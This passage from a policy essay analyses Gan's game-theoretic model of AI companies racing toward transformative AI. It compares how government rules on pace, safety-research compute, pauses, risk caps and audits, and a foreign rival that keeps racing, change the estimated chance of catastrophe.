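When one of *N* companies slows down, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times the stake. With two companies, the rival always slows down, but with four, the prize must be worth more than eight times the stake. One company's restraint is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up when there are more companies. The formula covers only small slowdowns from an equal start. In the last row of the table, the slowdown is so large that both rivals slow down somewhat, even at Gan's ratio.

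A joint pledge would not solve the problem in this model. If all three companies promised to use 0.06 percent, one that arrived a month earlier would lose 0.08 percent of its expected payoff to added danger but gain 2.75 percent from earlier income and better odds. However, Gan's companies choose their speed only once, so none can punish another for cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish cheating, and they sometimes keep to a safe pace without a government.

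### A rule for every company

With a common rule at 0.06 percent, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. If the government allows at most 12 months of delay, the best common share is 7.7 percent, the takeoff period lasts 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent. Much of the rule's benefit therefore comes from years of delay that a government worried about foreign competition may refuse.

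A rule can also apply to safety research. The next table combines Gan's results for a common rule with his results for a single developer facing the same hazard.

| Share of compute for safety research | Chance of catastrophe with no limit on delay | With at most 12 months of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 47% |
| 25% | 4% | 16% |

Using five times as much compute for safety research lowers risk by 31 percentage points when companies have only a year, but by only 2 points when they can take as long as they like, because slow development already leaves plenty of time to learn. A government that can obtain only a short delay therefore has a much stronger reason to regulate safety research too.

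### Competition and harm to others

Gan's companies race for two reasons. Each wants the prize, and each ignores most of the danger that it creates for the others. Together, these lead them to accept up to 8.3 percent of cumulative hazard for each month saved, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule. The next table removes the two causes separately. (The two middle figures in the last column follow from percentages that Gan reports.)

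| What drives the companies | Chance of catastrophe, main scenario | If full speed carries 25% |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, and ignoring harm to others | 75% | 25% |
| Only ignoring harm to others | 12% | 10% |
| Only the prize | 33% | 8% |
| Neither | 6% | 4% |

If the contest for the prize ends first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction from making both changes. If companies already take account of all the danger they add, ending the contest lowers the chance from 33 to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of that reduction. The order matters because each company otherwise bears only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the effect of every gain from speed, including the prize. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the reduction to the contest.

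At a 25 percent risk, the average falls to 44 percent. When speed is less dangerous, companies need a smaller reward to race as fast as Gan assumes, so the prize explains less. The split therefore depends partly on the assumed speed, and Gan does not present it as an estimate for the real industry.

The two causes suggest different remedies. A windfall clause, under which companies pledge to share extreme profits, would address the first by shrinking the prize. If the prize were worth as much as a company's stake, instead of three times as much, the companies would put about 8 percent of their compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. Legal liability addresses the second cause, but nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys everyone's assets. Liability would have to work through damages for smaller accidents, or through insurance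 that companies buy in advance.

### A foreign rival that keeps racing

A government cannot impose its rules on another country. In Gan's two-country model, the follower builds safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at its usual effort. The next table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe under various policies in the leading country.

| Leader's policy | If all danger ends when one country finishes | If both programmes run to completion |
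|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% capability research, 25% safety research | 41% | 86% |
| 2.5% capability research, usual safety research | 57% | 83% |
| 25% safety research, no slowdown | 57% | 99% |
| 0.85% capability research, 25% safety research | 67% | 67% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
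| 0.85% capability research, usual safety research | 72% | 72% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 97% |
| Cap on the monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |

Without the follower, the cap would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag would lower it to 68 percent. When the follower races, both rules make a catastrophe more likely than if the leader had raced too.

The cap and the lag do harm because they slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period. The follower has no such limit and draws nearly level. Both countries then run highly capable models for months, and the follower's models have had less safety research. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in a race to 47 under the cap and 36 under the lag. Fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole period, so more of it passes while both countries' models are weak.

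The leader stays ahead under both rules. A government that asked only whether a policy would let a rival overtake would approve them.

If the leader keeps a constant pace and the usual safety effort, 2.5 percent capability research is about the best choice. A slower pace makes the leader's own models safer but gives the follower more time to reach dangerous levels before the leader finishes. At 0.85 percent, the slowest pace that keeps the lead, the follower accounts for 59 of the 72 percentage points of risk. Raising safety research to 25 percent of compute lowers total risk from 57 percent in the 2.5 percent case to 41 percent, even when the leader does twice as much capability research.

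This ranking relies on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, for example by using its AI to defend against the other country's. If the follower's models stay dangerous until it finishes too, the 12-month pause drops from first place to the middle of the table, and the slowest policies become the best ones. A slow leader gives the follower less to copy and more time for its own safety research.

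In that case, the leader's safety findings may help most if the follower uses them. With 7.7 percent capability research and 25 percent safety research in the leading country, the risk is 90 percent when both programmes run to completion. The risk falls to 51 percent if the follower builds safety knowledge as fast as the leader does at its usual effort, and to 35 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. None of the domestic policies in the table does as well.

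### Proposals that rely on evaluation

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia each promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- a team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
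- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The headline of Duball's report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the commitments as "morally binding". The accord sets no penalties, although its text allows that the steps might later become law. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

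The accord mainly concerns evaluation. It does not limit speed or set a minimum for safety research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed as before. If the audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Faster development would offset part of the benefit of the added research.

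Gan's conclusion about speed follows from his assumptions, because in his equations no audit result can stop a model. In practice, a bad audit could persuade a board to delay. But the accord does not require companies to delay after a bad audit or to publish the results, so rivals might never learn that one of them had delayed.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. The accord could also help people who want stricter rules, because the auditors it calls for could later check compliance with a limit on the speed of AI development.

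OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, argues that democratic governments, rather than any single lab or company, should decide the pace of AI, with better information about what models can do. Khan (2026) goes through the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The plan would legally require testing before release, but a bad result could not block the release. The tests would reduce risk only if they changed what companies chose to do or led Congress to pass a stronger law.

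The same distinction applies to bills in Congress. A bill that requires companies to test models or report incidents regulates evaluation. Adding a power to block releases restrains companies, but only at the last step. A company could still train the model and use it to build a successor, and in Gan's model that internal research drives the race. To slow the race, a law would have to limit training, compute or the use of AI in research.

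### Proposals that limit speed

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) sets out four options that would do this for every frontier company in the United States. The first is a temporary pause, perhaps by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The group sees it as a stopgap. The second reserves at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. The third bars companies from using a model for AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training. The fourth caps the risk each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

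| Proposal | Lever it binds | Does it limit capability research? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Evaluation | No |
| OpenAI's framework | Evaluation | No |
| Pause | Restraint | Stops it |
| Minimum compute shares | Restraint and safety research | To 5 percent of compute |
| Lag on research models | Restraint | Only by limiting which models can help |
| Risk cap | Whichever the company chooses | Only when risk is near the cap |

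The minimum shares leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. This policy leaves a 41 percent risk for a racing follower in Gan's table, but it is still better than a full-speed race when both programmes run to completion.

The AI Futures Project would enforce the share for safety research by requiring companies to publish the code and results of that work, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used the compute to improve its models would be paying for work that also benefited its competitors, so auditors would not have to decide whether each project was really about safety. The group would start with about 5 percent of compute, which is small enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capability work, and raise the share once the arrangement seemed to work. Publication could also give a foreign follower the safety knowledge that matters so much in Gan's results.

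The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap ideal if assessors can apply it well, but the cap comes last in Gan's table. The group dislikes fixed compute shares because most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still weak. It would rather slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and better AI can help with alignment. Gan's results favor slowing down early, mainly because the developers in his model keep running their most dangerous AI systems while they wait.

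Gan's cap is also cruder than the one the AI Futures Project proposes. In his model, a company can only slow down and move compute into safety research. Under the project's version, it could also withdraw a misaligned model, choose a safer design or spend more on monitoring. Those measures might remove much of the leader's own risk, but they would not reduce the risk from a foreign follower. Under Gan's cap, the follower's models cause a catastrophe before the leader's do in 47 percent of cases. If the leader's models were harmless and the follower advanced along the same path, the follower's models would cause a catastrophe in at least that share of cases.

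The group recognises part of this problem, noting that spending more time at low capability may be better when rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models. It also argues that slowing down at home need not let China win, because Chinese companies would have less to copy, China might adopt similar rules, and the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. Speeding up then would protect the lead, but Gan's results show that the danger can rise sharply before the lead is gone.

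Evidence about how long takeoff will last could change the best time to pause. In Gan's model, if takeoff at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the best time for the leader to pause alone would move from the start to month 14.8. With that pause, the risk would be 49 percent, compared with 29 percent in the 18-month scenario.

### Do these rules protect incumbents?

Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The way governments consult can add to that suspicion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy about a federal framework that officials had reviewed with the largest companies but not published.

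The AI Futures Project points out that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, because they depend on judgement. A limit on compute shares would be harder to abuse because it applies to all frontier companies equally. The group would also apply pacing only above a specified level of capability, which would spare most small developers.

Requiring every company to divert the same percentage of its compute from capability research can preserve the leader's advantage, because a company with ten times as many chips would still have ten times as much compute for that research. An absolute limit on capability compute would constrain the largest companies first and let smaller ones catch up. That would be fairer to the smaller companies, but closer competition makes races more dangerous in several models, including Armstrong's.

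In Gan's main scenario, two racing companies put 11 percent of compute into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four put in 95 percent and face 81 percent. Someone who cared only about this risk might therefore welcome barriers to entry, which protect incumbents. Requiring every company to use the same low share can weaken this argument, because the number of companies then no longer affects how fast they go. In the version of the model where total danger does not depend on the number of companies, it no longer affects the risk either. If each extra company adds danger of its own, part of the safety case for protecting incumbents remains.

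### Antitrust

Competitors who agree to develop more slowly may break competition law. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the accord's plan for regular meetings to set safety standards may already raise antitrust concerns. He also cites guidance from the US Department of Justice, which evaluates qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting case by case instead of banning them. He thinks his model supports treating standards for pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

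The distinction is not entirely clear, because a slower pace gives customers more compute for today's models but also delays better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so it cannot show whether customers would gain or lose overall.

A limit set by law would avoid much of the difficulty of coordinating, since companies would not have to negotiate it among themselves. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Without a law, companies that are afraid to discuss their plans may struggle to move from racing to restraint, even at the levels of danger where Fudenberg and Koh's model allows either outcome.
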